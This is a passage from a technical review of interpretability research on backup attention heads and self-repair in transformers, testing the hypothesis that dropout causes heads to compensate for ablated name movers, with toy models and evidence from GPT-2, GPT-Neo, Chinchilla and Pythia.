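| 0 | 72.9% | 2.57 | 0.07 | none |
| 1 | 24.3% | 1.73 | 0.16 | 73% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.89 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.67 | 2% |

The last column multiplies the increase in loss by the probability of each case. Almost three quarters of the loss that compensation could save comes from passes in which a single name mover fails, and only about 2% from passes in which all three do. If dropout produced the backup heads, it mostly did so by rewarding compensation when a single name mover failed. The response to the full knockout would then extend what the model had learned to do for milder damage.

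Gong and colleagues' results fit this reading. Their score identified the known backups about equally well whether they removed one name mover or all three, and the backups' outputs rose steadily as they scaled the name movers down. But any head whose attention depends smoothly on how much of the name is already in the residual stream would also respond gradually, whether or not the model was trained with dropout.

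### Why dropout rewards sharing

A toy model, not taken from any of the papers, shows which arrangement of heads dropout favours. Suppose the outputs of n heads should sum to 1, and the loss is the squared difference between their sum and 1. Each head outputs W/n, so the sum is W when dropout is off. During training, dropout sets each head's output to zero with probability p and otherwise multiplies it by 1/(1 − p).

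The average total is still W, but the total now varies from pass to pass. The variance of one head's contribution is c(W/n)², where c = p/(1 − p), and the variances of n independent heads add up to (c/n)W². The expected squared error is the squared error of the average plus the variance:

expected loss = (1 − W)² + (c/n)W²

The loss is smallest at W = n/(n + c), where it equals c/(n + c). With p = 0.1, c is 0.111:

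| Number of heads | Best W | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| 11 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

A second head nearly halves the loss, because the two heads rarely fail together and each failure removes only half of the signal. Each further head reduces the loss by less. Without dropout, c is zero, and any number of heads reaches a loss of zero as long as W is 1, so training doesn't favor three heads over one.

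Dropout also favours equal shares. If head i writes w<sub>i</sub>, the variance is c times the sum of the squares w<sub>i</sub>², and for a given total this sum is smallest when all the shares are the same. Suppose one head writes 0.9, the best value for a head working alone, and a second head writes nothing. If the second head starts to write 0.01, the expected loss falls by about 0.002, so in this model training will keep increasing the second head's share.

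This is Hinton and colleagues' argument about co-adaptation, applied to attention heads. It fits the IOI circuit fairly well, since the circuit has more than one head for most of its functions. In a real network, a head that helps with one task has less capacity for others, which would limit how many heads perform the same task.

### From sharing to backup

Sharing alone does not produce backup heads. In the toy model, each head writes the same amount whether or not the others are present, so removing one of three equal heads reduces the total by a third. Sharing makes the model robust because losing a head removes less of the total, but the model has no self-repair.

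In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the eight known backups contribute 0.07 each on average in the intact model, about a twelfth of what a name mover contributes, according to Gong and colleagues' figures. Their total contribution triples when the name movers are removed. The dropout hypothesis has to explain both the unequal shares and the increase.

Dropout can train backup heads if some heads can react to others. Suppose the toy model has two heads in different layers, and the later head can vary how much it writes depending on whether the earlier head's signal is in the residual stream. The expected loss is then lowest if the earlier head writes the full 1 whenever it is present, and the later head writes 1 only when the earlier head is missing. The earlier head is missing in a tenth of all passes. The expected loss in those passes is 0.1, as for any single head, because dropout can also remove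 the later head. The overall expected loss is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

| Arrangement of two heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| One works, the other is always idle | 0.100 |
| Both share the work equally | 0.053 |
| The later head works only when the earlier one is missing | 0.010 |

A backup is therefore five times better than sharing in this model. Sharing makes each failure less harmful but adds a second head that can fail, while a backup adds no randomness as long as the first head works. This is the best theoretical argument for the dropout hypothesis. It predicts heads that contribute little in the intact model and much more when an earlier head fails.

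Training could produce such a head gradually. When dropout removes a name mover's link, the logit of "Mary" is too low and the loss is high. Updates then strengthen any later head that attends to "Mary" when the stream at the last token contains little of the name. In the other passes, extra copies of the name help less and may interfere with the head's other functions, so updates weaken its attention to "Mary" when the name is already there. Over many passes, the head's attention comes to depend on whether an earlier head has already copied the name.

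McDougall, Conmy and their co-authors calculated from GPT-2 small's weights that it has wiring of this kind. But the calculation describes the trained model, and the same weights could have formed for a reason other than dropout. Dropout makes name movers fail often by cutting attention links at random, but name movers in a model trained without dropout still work badly on some unusual sentences. Training on those sentences could also favor a later head that compensates.

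A head can react only to heads in earlier layers, which limits what dropout can explain. A backup in layer 11 can react to all three name movers, and at least one of them loses its link in 27% of passes. A backup in layer 10 can react only to the two in layer 9, and at least one of those loses its link in 19% of passes. The listed backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9 themselves and can't react to any of the name movers, so for these two heads dropout could at most have encouraged sharing.

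The dropout argument also gives no particular reason for how four of the eight backup heads behave in the intact model. A head that training had shaped to replace a name mover should write "Mary", but only the other four resemble name movers before the knockout.

### Redundant heads in other models

Well before anyone discovered backup heads, researchers knew that transformers could lose many of their heads without much harm. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from a translation model and from Google's language model BERT. The translation model's encoder, which processes the sentence to be translated, has 96 heads. Removing one head at a time made a statistically significant difference for only eight of them, and for four of those eight, the translations improved. They could also remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and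 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss.

These models were trained with dropout, so the results are what the hypothesis would predict, but they are weak evidence for it because there was no comparison with models trained without dropout. Removing heads one at a time also cannot show which heads have backups, as Wang and colleagues' OR example illustrates.

Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, but they point out that parts are more likely to look redundant on a narrow task. Two heads may do different things across all of the model's training text and still do the same thing on sentences about Mary and John. Any large model could therefore have heads that look like backups, whether or not it was trained with dropout.

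### Training with whole heads or layers missing

Some researchers have modified dropout to remove larger parts of a network. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, introduced LayerDrop, which skips whole layers at random during training. They could then extract smaller networks of various depths from the trained one and use them without further training, with limited loss of performance. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, randomly dropped whole attention heads during training to keep a small number of heads from dominating the others.

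LayerDrop supports one step of the argument, that a transformer can learn to work without large parts if they are often missing during training. But GPT-2 was trained with neither LayerDrop nor DropHead, so whole heads were never dropped during its training. The toy model removes whole heads, so it describes DropHead better than it describes GPT-2. For GPT-2, it applies only to the part of a name mover's output that depends on a single attention weight.

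DropHead's purpose also fits the toy model's prediction of sharing better than its prediction of backups. Spreading the work over more heads makes a model less dependent on any one of them, but it does not require any head to change its behaviour when another is missing. To test whether DropHead causes such changes, researchers would have to ablate heads in models trained with and without it and measure how the remaining heads' direct effects change.

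### Dropout and superposition

Spare copies take up room that a network could use for something else. Experiments on very small networks have had mixed results on whether dropout still leads to copies when room is scarce. These experiments study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Superposition works best when the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input.

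*Superposition and Dropout* describes small networks that compress a list of features into a few neurons and then reconstruct it. With five sparse features and two neurons, a network trained without dropout represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Networks trained with dropout on the neurons never represented all five. At most, they placed features in opposite pairs, and the features lined up with individual neurons. Larger networks with 20 features and five neurons also showed less superposition with dropout when features were sparse.

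A network trained without dropout still had much more superposition than the dropout network when its training was stopped at the same performance level, so slower learning alone does not explain the effect. A milder dropout rate of 0.15 gave results in between.

The post attributes the reduction to the chance that dropout disturbs a feature. If a feature uses k neurons, dropout leaves all of them alone with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so spreading a feature over more neurons makes some disturbance more likely. Spreading was useful in the earlier toy model because each failure did less harm and the heads did not interfere with each other. In the compressed networks, features share neurons and interfere, and dropout led to fewer features with more space for each.

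This counts somewhat against the idea that dropout automatically creates backups. When a feature lines up with one neuron, no other neuron holds a copy, so losing that neuron removes the feature. GPT-2 small may have been in a similar position, since it underfitted its training text and probably had little spare capacity.

The one exception was that dropout slightly increased superposition when features differed in importance and were not sparse, because it encouraged the networks to represent the less important features weakly. The post attributes this to a need for some initial redundancy, but describes its explanations as mostly speculative.

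A reader of the post had expected dropout to increase superposition, because it should force a transformer to have redundant circuits across different MLPs. The reader later suggested that dropout could both reduce superposition inside each component and increase redundancy between components. That would reconcile the experiments with the hypothesis that dropout trains backup heads. The post's author had not tested transformers and expected the effect there to be more complex.

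Liu and colleagues proposed a similar idea after experiments on editing facts in BERT models. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, but they found no significant difference with another. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so editing one leaves others in place. They did not look for these copies, and several copies of a fact would be closer to sharing than to a head that contributes more when another fails.

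## Compensation in models trained without dropout

If dropout causes backup heads, models trained without it should have few or none. Researchers have found compensation in at least two such models, GPT-Neo and Chinchilla 7B. They did not repeat the name mover experiment in either model, so comparisons with GPT-2 small require some care.

### An informal check on GPT-Neo

Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers who discovered the backup heads, described a check on GPT-Neo in a reply to Arora. Conmy's impression was that compensation still occurs in models trained without dropout, "just to a lesser extent".

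Conmy gave the model ten random tokens followed by the same ten again, which is a task for induction heads. Four heads in layer 6 attended in the induction pattern, and Conmy ablated them in different combinations:

| Heads ablated | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| 6.1 | rises |
| 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 | falls |
| 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11, with 6.1 already ablated | rises |

Heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 hurt the model's predictions while head 6.1 was present and helped after it was removed. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small similarly switched from hurting to helping after the knockout.

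Head 10.7, however, comes after two of the name movers, so its output can change when they are ablated. The four GPT-Neo heads are all in one layer, so ablating 6.1 cannot change what the other three write. Conmy guessed that the model uses their outputs differently when 6.1 is missing, which would place the response in later layers. Their effect on the loss could even change sign without any such response, because the effect of a fixed change in the logits depends on which wrong tokens already have high probability, and removing 6.1 changes that too. Measuring the direct effects of later components before and after the ablation would show whether they respond, but Conmy reported only the loss.

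Conmy's check shows that the effects of these heads are not additive in a model trained without dropout, but it is weaker evidence that some heads step in when others are removed. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads are generally not self-repaired, and Conmy's result is compatible with that, because removing head 6.1 raised the loss.

All of this depends on whether EleutherAI, the research group that developed GPT-Neo, trained it without dropout. A configuration file based on the smallest GPT-Neo sets attention, residual and embedding dropout to zero. *Card View for COP*, a list of open problems in interpretability, also describes GPT-Neo as trained without dropout. It suggests using the model to test whether dropout causes the compensation for lost name movers, but gives no results.

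Configuration files are not entirely reliable evidence of whether a model was trained with dropout. In *Set dropout in config.json to be 0 ?*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user called hails noted that the file for GPT-NeoX-20B, a later EleutherAI model, listed dropout even though the model's paper described training without it. For GPT-Neo, the file and the list match Arora's recollection, so the setting is fairly certain.

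Conmy's phrase "to a lesser extent" is harder to interpret. GPT-Neo has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small and the same width, but half of its layers use local attention, which reaches back only a limited distance. Arora called it a very unusual model for its size. In the same thread, Nanda found that its token embeddings have an average length of 11.4, most of which comes from a constant vector of length 11 shared by all tokens. *Card View for COP* notes that GPT-Neo seems to solve IOI by combining MLP layers. If so, it may have no close counterpart to GPT-2's name movers. Any of these features, instead of dropout, could explain a difference in compensation.

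### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied compensation much more systematically in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model with about 7 billion parameters. They state that it was trained without any dropout. It was also trained without stochastic depth or layer dropout, which skip whole layers at random, so nothing in the training procedure deliberately removed parts of the model.

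The experiment used 1,209 prompts from a collection of factual statements. Each prompt names a subject and a relation, such as Honus Wagner and the sport he played, and the model has to supply the answer, in this case baseball. For every prompt, the researchers first ran the intact model and recorded the direct effect of each attention layer and each MLP layer on the logit of the model's top answer. They subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary so that a shift shared by all logits would not count as an effect.

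Then they applied resample ablation to one attention layer at the last token, using replacements from 15 other prompts, and recorded all the direct effects again. On average, the ablation reduced the layer's direct effect to about zero.

In their first example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer. Almost all the other attention layers stayed the same. The researchers called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Many later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, now lowered it less.

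They went on to ablate every layer on every prompt. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later attention and MLP layers and called the sum the compensatory effect:

compensatory effect = Σ (change in later attention layers) + Σ (change in later MLP layers)

The MLP in the same layer as the ablated attention counts as later because it runs after the attention. Apart from changes in normalisation, this sum equals self-repair.

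For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line across prompts relating the layer's direct effect to the compensatory effect of removing it. The fit was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the damage the model repaired. If a model always restored a tenth of what it lost, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but 90% of the damage would remain.

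The slope of the line gives the amount repaired. It was below one for every layer past layer 13, so the compensation was incomplete. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The relationship did not hold in the earliest or last layers of the model. Early attention layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, but removing them did a lot of damage, presumably because later layers depend on their output. The last layers had large direct effects, but there are few layers after them to compensate.

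### How much of the response came from attention

The dropout hypothesis is about attention heads, so it matters how much of the Hydra effect comes from attention layers. McGrath and colleagues found that changes in later attention made up a considerably larger part of the response when they ablated earlier layers. By layer 22, the MLP response predicted the compensation considerably better than the attention response did, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit. The 92% figure is therefore for a layer where attention hardly compensates. They don't split the 70% figure between attention and MLPs.

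The evidence for compensating attention consists of examples, such as layer 20 responding to the loss of layer 18, and the larger attention response at earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues describe the examples as largely anecdotal. The full experiment confirms the attention response, but they report no number for it.

McGrath and colleagues measured whole attention layers rather than individual heads. A layer's contribution could therefore have risen only because one of its heads opposed the answer less, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small, and not because a backup head compensated. They list as open questions what the responding heads detect in the residual stream and whether the same heads respond in different contexts.

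### Single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama

Removing a whole attention layer is much more drastic than dropout, so removing one head at a time is a closer test.

Rushing and Nanda did this in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They used ordinary text from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, instead of the narrow prompts of earlier studies. For Pythia and GPT-2, they used a million tokens. They applied resample ablation to one head at a time and calculated the self-repair that followed.

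Because most heads matter for only a small share of tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which that head had the largest direct effect, to avoid measuring noise. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in all the model families and at several sizes. The self-repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head usually still reduced the model's performance.

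The amount of repair varied widely between tokens. For the same head in Pythia-410M, the model could make up almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Head 20.14 often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect poorly predicted how far the logit would fall when Rushing and Nanda removed the head. Removing single heads thus gave irregular results too, although they had suspected that the irregularity in earlier results came from removing whole layers.

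These results extend the evidence to ordinary text, but they do not show which components cause the repair. Some self-repaired heads in Pythia-1B are in the last layer. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each Pythia layer, so no head or MLP comes after those heads, and the repair can only come from the final normalisation. Self-repair of these last-layer heads can therefore be explained without any training pressure for backup heads.

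Rushing and Nanda do not give the models' dropout settings. For Pythia, the best clue is GPT-NeoX-20B, since EleutherAI built both with the same software and a similar design, but that is only indirect. The evidence for each model in the experiments is uneven:

| Model | Dropout in training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | very probably 0.1 | settings of its predecessor GPT; later documentation |
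| GPT-Neo | none | configuration file; list of open problems |
| Chinchilla 7B | none | statement by McGrath and colleagues |
| Pythia | probably none | a closely related model trained without it |
| Llama-7B | not stated | – |

If dropout were the main source of self-repair, GPT-2 should show more of it than models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda describe self-repair as robust across model families and do not single out GPT-2. But they were not looking for such a difference, and the models vary in size, data and architecture. Their method also counts every kind of later change together, so GPT-2 could have many more backup heads than Pythia and still show a similar total if other processes produced most of the self-repair in both.

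*Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes compensation in newer instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, but it also doesn't give their dropout settings. Developers sometimes use dropout only in fine-tuning, but fine-tuning seems unlikely to be the source of the compensation, because the same response appeared in the paper's experiments on the base models, before instruction tuning.

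### Two heads that trade places during training

All these experiments examine a finished model. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, instead followed two heads through the training of Pythia-14M and found that each head's importance changed over time.

The study examined how Pythia-14M distinguishes the meanings of ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, the study measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the ambiguous word, and compared these distances with people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The better the distances predict the ratings, the better the model distinguishes the meanings. The distances explained about 15% of the variation in the ratings.

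Rivière and Trott looked for heads whose attention to the telling word ("marinated" or "friendly") rose as performance improved. Two heads in layer 3 stood out, which they number 3.1 and 3.2, counting from one. At each of 154 checkpoints saved during training, they zeroed the weights that determine where a head attends and measured performance again.

In Pythia-14M, disabling head 3.1 did more harm early in training, and disabling head 3.2 did more harm later, a shift Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". Disabling both heads hurt performance more consistently throughout training. Rivière and Trott also disabled six promising heads in the larger Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads to Pythia-14M's 24, and found effects about 30 times smaller. They suggest that the functions of the larger model's heads overlap.

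If Pythia was trained without dropout, this is evidence that heads with overlapping functions can form without it. Overlap alone does not show that one head changes its output when another is removed. Heads 3.1 and 3.2 are in the same layer, so removing one cannot affect the other's output within a single run of the model. They exchanged roles over thousands of training steps, through changes in the weights.

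The two heads also behaved differently. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 3.1 still attended to "friendly", while head 3.2 mostly attended to "of", the word just before "lamb". The heads overlapped on the original sentences because the word that settled the meaning came immediately before the ambiguous one. Wang and colleagues described this situation, in which parts with different functions look redundant on a narrow task.

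### Does the Hydra effect disprove the hypothesis?

McGrath and colleagues write that they "disprove" the hypothesis that dropout is responsible for self-repair, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still compensates. This shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still cause or strengthen it in models that are trained with it.

Dropout is not necessary for compensation in general. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates, which refutes the claim that models compensate only because of dropout. The GPT-Neo check also supports this conclusion.

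But Wang and colleagues were explaining the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and dropout could have caused those even if something else caused the Hydra effect in Chinchilla. Dropout could also strengthen a tendency that all transformers have. Conmy's impression that the effect is weaker in GPT-Neo would fit that possibility, and the Chinchilla experiment doesn't rule it out.

The experiments also differ in almost every respect:

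| | Wang and colleagues | McGrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, about 0.12 billion parameters | Chinchilla 7B, about 7 billion parameters |
| Task | repeat a name from the prompt | recall a fact |
| Removed | three heads in two layers | one whole attention or MLP layer |
| Replacement | average output on similar sentences | output on other prompts |
| Response measured in | individual heads | whole attention and MLP layers |

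Size may matter most here, since Chinchilla 7B has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. A large model may have enough capacity for several layers to recall the same fact, whereas a small model might develop backup heads only if something specific, such as dropout, favors them. Disabling heads has much smaller effects in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-14M, which is consistent with more overlap in larger models.

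The amounts of compensation do not show whether dropout causes it either. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, GPT-2 small made up for 89% of the name movers' lost direct effect, compared with about 70% for the middle layers of Chinchilla. The 89% is for the difference between two names' logits after zero ablation, while the 70% is for a single answer's logit after resample ablation. Different prompts or a different kind of ablation could easily account for a gap of this size without any effect from dropout.

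McGrath and colleagues regard the Hydra effect in Chinchilla and the backup heads in GPT-2 as the same phenomenon, and suggest that it may be universal, meaning that different networks tend to develop it independently. The two are similar in that later attention contributes more when earlier attention is removed, and components that had opposed the answer oppose it less. If they are the same, whatever causes compensation in Chinchilla probably causes it in GPT-2 too.

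This weakens the dropout hypothesis without refuting it. Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as an explanation for GPT-2's resilience, which was surprising at the time. Because training without dropout can also produce compensation, that resilience alone is now poor evidence for the hypothesis. Supporting it would require showing that GPT-2 compensates more than a similar model trained without dropout, or in a different way, and no one has measured how much such a model compensates.

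### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues suggest that Chinchilla may compensate because training itself sometimes damages parts of a network. Each update changes all the weights at once, so an update that improves one component could break another. Under this kind of "natural dropout", a network would benefit from being robust to failing layers. They stress that this is a conjecture and mention superposition as a possible alternative.

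Natural dropout would keep the central idea of the original hypothesis, that networks compensate because their parts failed during training, and drop only the claim that a deliberate procedure caused the failures. The two kinds of failure would probably have different effects. Under ordinary dropout, a name mover that fails in one pass usually works in the next, so training could reward a later head for helping only when needed.

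When an update breaks a component, the component stays broken until later updates repair it. Until then, training would favour any other head that can take over its work. Once the original component recovers, training would do little to preserve the replacement's ability as a reserve. The replacement might instead keep doing the work, which would look more like a transfer of the role than a backup. Natural dropout would train heads to respond to a failure only if failures recurred often enough for training to favour the response itself.

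Rivière and Trott's results show that heads can lose importance during training, but not that anything broke. Head 3.1 may have become less useful because head 3.2 had learned to do the work better. Performance measured in layer 3 dipped temporarily between steps 5,000 and 50,000, which could reflect some disturbance, but the dip was milder when they measured performance in whichever layer did best at the time.

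One test would be to track the direct effects of heads through training and look for sudden collapses. If the conjecture is right, later heads should begin to compensate for a component after it has failed, and components that failed more often should have stronger backups. Pythia is a good candidate because EleutherAI published its checkpoints and extra training runs from different random starting weights. But the checkpoints are mostly about 1,000 steps apart, so a failure that training repaired within a few hundred steps would not show up in them.

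An experiment that causes the failures would be more convincing. Researchers could train a model without dropout, interrupt training many times to scramble the weights of one head, and compare the finished model with one from an undisturbed run. If repeated damage does not increase compensation, rare accidental damage is unlikely to explain the Hydra effect.

### Models that differ only in dropout

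The direct way to test the original hypothesis is to train the same model with and without dropout and remove the same kind of head from both. No published study appears to have done this.

Liu, Bauer and Manning have come closest to testing whether dropout causes backup heads. They pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Each model saw its training text only once, as is usual for large language models. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training also gave worse results than using none.

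Some evidence on redundancy comes from editing facts in BERT. The editing method MEND worked better without dropout. It uses the gradient for a desired answer to calculate a change in the model's weights. Dropout made no significant difference for ReFT, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters the vectors that pass through the model.

This pattern fits their suggestion that dropout scatters copies of a fact. A change to the weights may miss some copies, whereas an edit to the residual stream can override their combined output. But MEND might work better without dropout for an unrelated reason. Those models were better at their tasks in general, and their gradients may have been easier for MEND to use.

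Even if dropout does scatter facts, this is only weak evidence about backup heads, since Liu and colleagues did not remove any heads or measure direct effects. BERT also differs from GPT-2 in that its heads can attend to words on both sides of a gap the model has to fill.

The Pythia models would be better suited to a head-removal experiment, especially as they cover three dropout rates. If name movers in such a model lose their link to the right name independently, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-2, the failures become much more common at the higher rate:

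| Dropout rate | At least one of three name movers loses its link | All three lose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 0.1 | 27.1% of passes | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 65.7% of passes | 2.7% |

If the dropout hypothesis is right, compensation should be higher at a dropout rate of 0.1 than at 0, and higher still at 0.3. Similar compensation at all three rates would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If compensation rose with the dropout rate but was already substantial at 0, dropout would be one cause among several.

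For a fair comparison, researchers would have to train several models at each dropout rate and find the name movers in each one, because models trained from different random starting weights may use different heads for the same task. They would also have to compare models that perform equally well, since a model with dropout learns more slowly. The deciding measurement is the change in each later head's direct effect, since total self-repair also includes the effects of normalisation and the MLP layers. Training some models with attention dropout alone would also help, because it is the only kind that can cut a name mover's link to a name.

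The cost of training is not a serious obstacle at the size of GPT-2 small. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, describes training a model of that size from scratch and then training it again without dropout. Thomas was testing how this would change the loss on test text from a baseline of 3.692, not studying backup heads. The experiment needs two such models, differing in little besides dropout, as its starting point.

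## The view that backup heads have other jobs

After learning that GPT-Neo seemed to have backup heads, Arora suggested that such heads "could have other main functions" and happen to be useful on the task being studied, so they take over when the main heads are missing. This explanation does not require dropout.

On this view, training rewards each backup head for its work on other text and doesn't need to reward it for being a backup. This fits Wang and colleagues' point that parts of a model can look redundant on a narrow task. IOI is very narrow, since in all 15 templates one person gives or says something to another.

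Having other jobs could explain why the heads exist, but not why they contribute more after an ablation. A head with another main job might add a little to the logit of "Mary" as a side effect, but it would add the same amount with or without the name movers. In GPT-2 small, the known backups' total contribution triples after the name movers are ablated.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda propose a mechanism that could fill this gap, the iterative inference hypothesis, which they describe as speculative. It is based on the observation that a transformer builds up its prediction over many layers, with no single component supplying the right token, and can stay fairly accurate even without its final layer. The hypothesis is that many components correct part of the error left in the prediction so far, instead of preparing inputs for one dedicated later component.

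Several heads may then be able to do the same task. An earlier component writes a request into the residual stream, meaning a signal that the task remains to be done. The first capable head to read the request does the task and probably also writes a signal that it is done, so later heads do little. On the IOI sentence, this would work as follows:

1. By the end of layer 8, the S-inhibition heads have written a signal at the last token that steers attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". This is the request.
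2. In layer 9, the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 read it, attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the stream.
3. In layer 10, the backup head 10.6 reads a stream that contains both the request and the copied name. It adds only 0.07 to the logit difference.
4. If researchers ablate the name movers, the copied name disappears but the request stays. Head 10.6 now adds 0.21.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the important information in the request is whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had other names and extra filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation of the same outputs. When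 they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

The signal therefore amounts to "avoid the name after 'and'" for "Mary and John", and partly to "attend to the name after 'and'" for "John and Mary". Its content isn't specific to the three name movers, so any later head that can look up a name by its position and copy it could also use the signal.

A toy model, not taken from any of the papers, shows how this produces backups. Suppose several heads in successive layers should together write 1, and each writes 80% of what is still missing:

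w<sub>k</sub> = 0.8 · (1 − s<sub>k−1</sub>)

Here w<sub>k</sub> is what head k writes and s<sub>k−1</sub> is the total before it.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads present | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Head 1 ablated | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

Without head 1, which had supplied 0.80, the total falls by only about 0.03, so the later heads replace 96% of its contribution. Head 2 looks like a backup, although all three heads follow the same rule. Training could favour this rule with or without dropout, since it lowers the training loss whenever the earlier heads fall short.

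### Evidence for the hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda give three pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. The most direct is that they saw backup heads moving names in ordinary text. This suggests that name movers and backup name movers, which researchers had thought of as different kinds of head, can do the same work. But Rushing and Nanda give no figures and do not say which of the eight backups did this. They also do not say whether the usual name movers were inactive in those cases, as one would expect if the backups mostly do work that earlier heads have left undone.

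In a second experiment, Rushing and Nanda replaced the backup heads' usual input with the residual stream that the name movers read. The backup heads then began to move names. This suggests that both kinds of head respond to the same signal, and that the backups need nothing from the layers in between.

However, as Rushing and Nanda point out, the transplant is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer between the two points. It removes the name movers' output along with everything else, so it is a more drastic version of the original knockout. It shows that the request is enough to activate the backups, but not which of the removed components had been suppressing them, or whether the backups learned to respond because of dropout.

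The third piece of evidence, on the signal that a task is done, comes from Rushing and Nanda, who added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads and ran the model again. Some heads, which they call self-repressing, then had a smaller direct effect. When they added the output of one such head, 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, at one, three and five times its normal strength, its direct effect fell in proportion.

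A self-repressing head may be responding to its own output as a sign that the work is done. But LayerNorm could be a simpler explanation for part of the drop in its direct effect. Adding a large vector to the residual stream increases the scale LayerNorm divides by, which weakens everything else the head reads. Adding a random vector of the same size would be a useful control. Normalisation is unlikely to explain everything, because other heads are self-reinforcing (their direct effect grows when they receive their own output), and some show a mixture of both responses.

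The experiment also does not directly address the question about backups, because it shows one head responding to itself, while a backup has to respond to a different, earlier head. Rushing and Nanda do not connect head 21.1 to any backup behaviour.

### Problems with the "done" signal

The order of the heads in GPT-2 small only partly fits the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda write that the name movers are in earlier layers than the backups, but backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9 along with two name movers. No name mover has written any output when these two backups run, so a "done" signal cannot explain why they contribute little.

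Head 10.0 comes after 9.6 and 9.9, so the stream it reads already contains the name "Mary", but it still copies the name strongly enough to count as a name mover. Heads 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 read the same stream and contribute much less, so the difference must come from the heads' own weights. At most, then, the "done" signal reduces a head's contribution by an amount that varies between heads.

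*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) raises a different difficulty in its study of retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. In Pythia-410M, the backup response grew as the first ten retrieval heads were ablated one by one. A further experiment removed only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the input of selected later heads. The backup heads hardly responded, and on average their direct effect stayed the same or fell slightly.

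If a backup head responded directly to the retrieval heads' output as a "done" signal, hiding that output from it should have had the same effect as a full ablation. The signal may instead reach the backups through other components, which still had access to the output in this experiment. Iterative inference allows for that, but the result does not fit the simple version, in which a backup responds to the copied answer itself. The result may not carry over to GPT-2 small, where McDougall and co-authors calculated from the weights and found a direct route from name movers to backups.

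*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a rival account of which heads respond to ablation. According to the paper, seven of the later IOI heads follow its rule for graded ablations, and all seven are counterweights (heads that oppose the answer in the intact model) rather than heads that take over an unfinished task.

GPT-Neo is also a difficult case for the hypothesis. Arora noted that the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into logits partway through the network, fails completely on it. GPT-Neo therefore lacks one of the main signs of gradual prediction, yet it still seems to compensate. It may build its predictions gradually in a form that the logit lens does not detect, perhaps because of the large constant vector in its embeddings.

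### What the backup heads do elsewhere

Arora suggests that the main job of backup heads is something other than moving names. Under iterative inference, they move names too, but in other sentences. Both can be true, since one head can do several jobs.

The broadest evidence on this comes from Kissane and colleagues, who inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. These vectors are called features, and many of them correspond to a recognisable pattern in text. Since the autoencoder receives the 12 heads' outputs side by side, each feature vector d<sub>i</sub> splits into 12 pieces, one for each head. The share of head k in feature i is the length of its piece divided by the sum of all the lengths:

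share = ‖d<sub>i,k</sub>‖ / Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖d<sub>i,j</sub>‖

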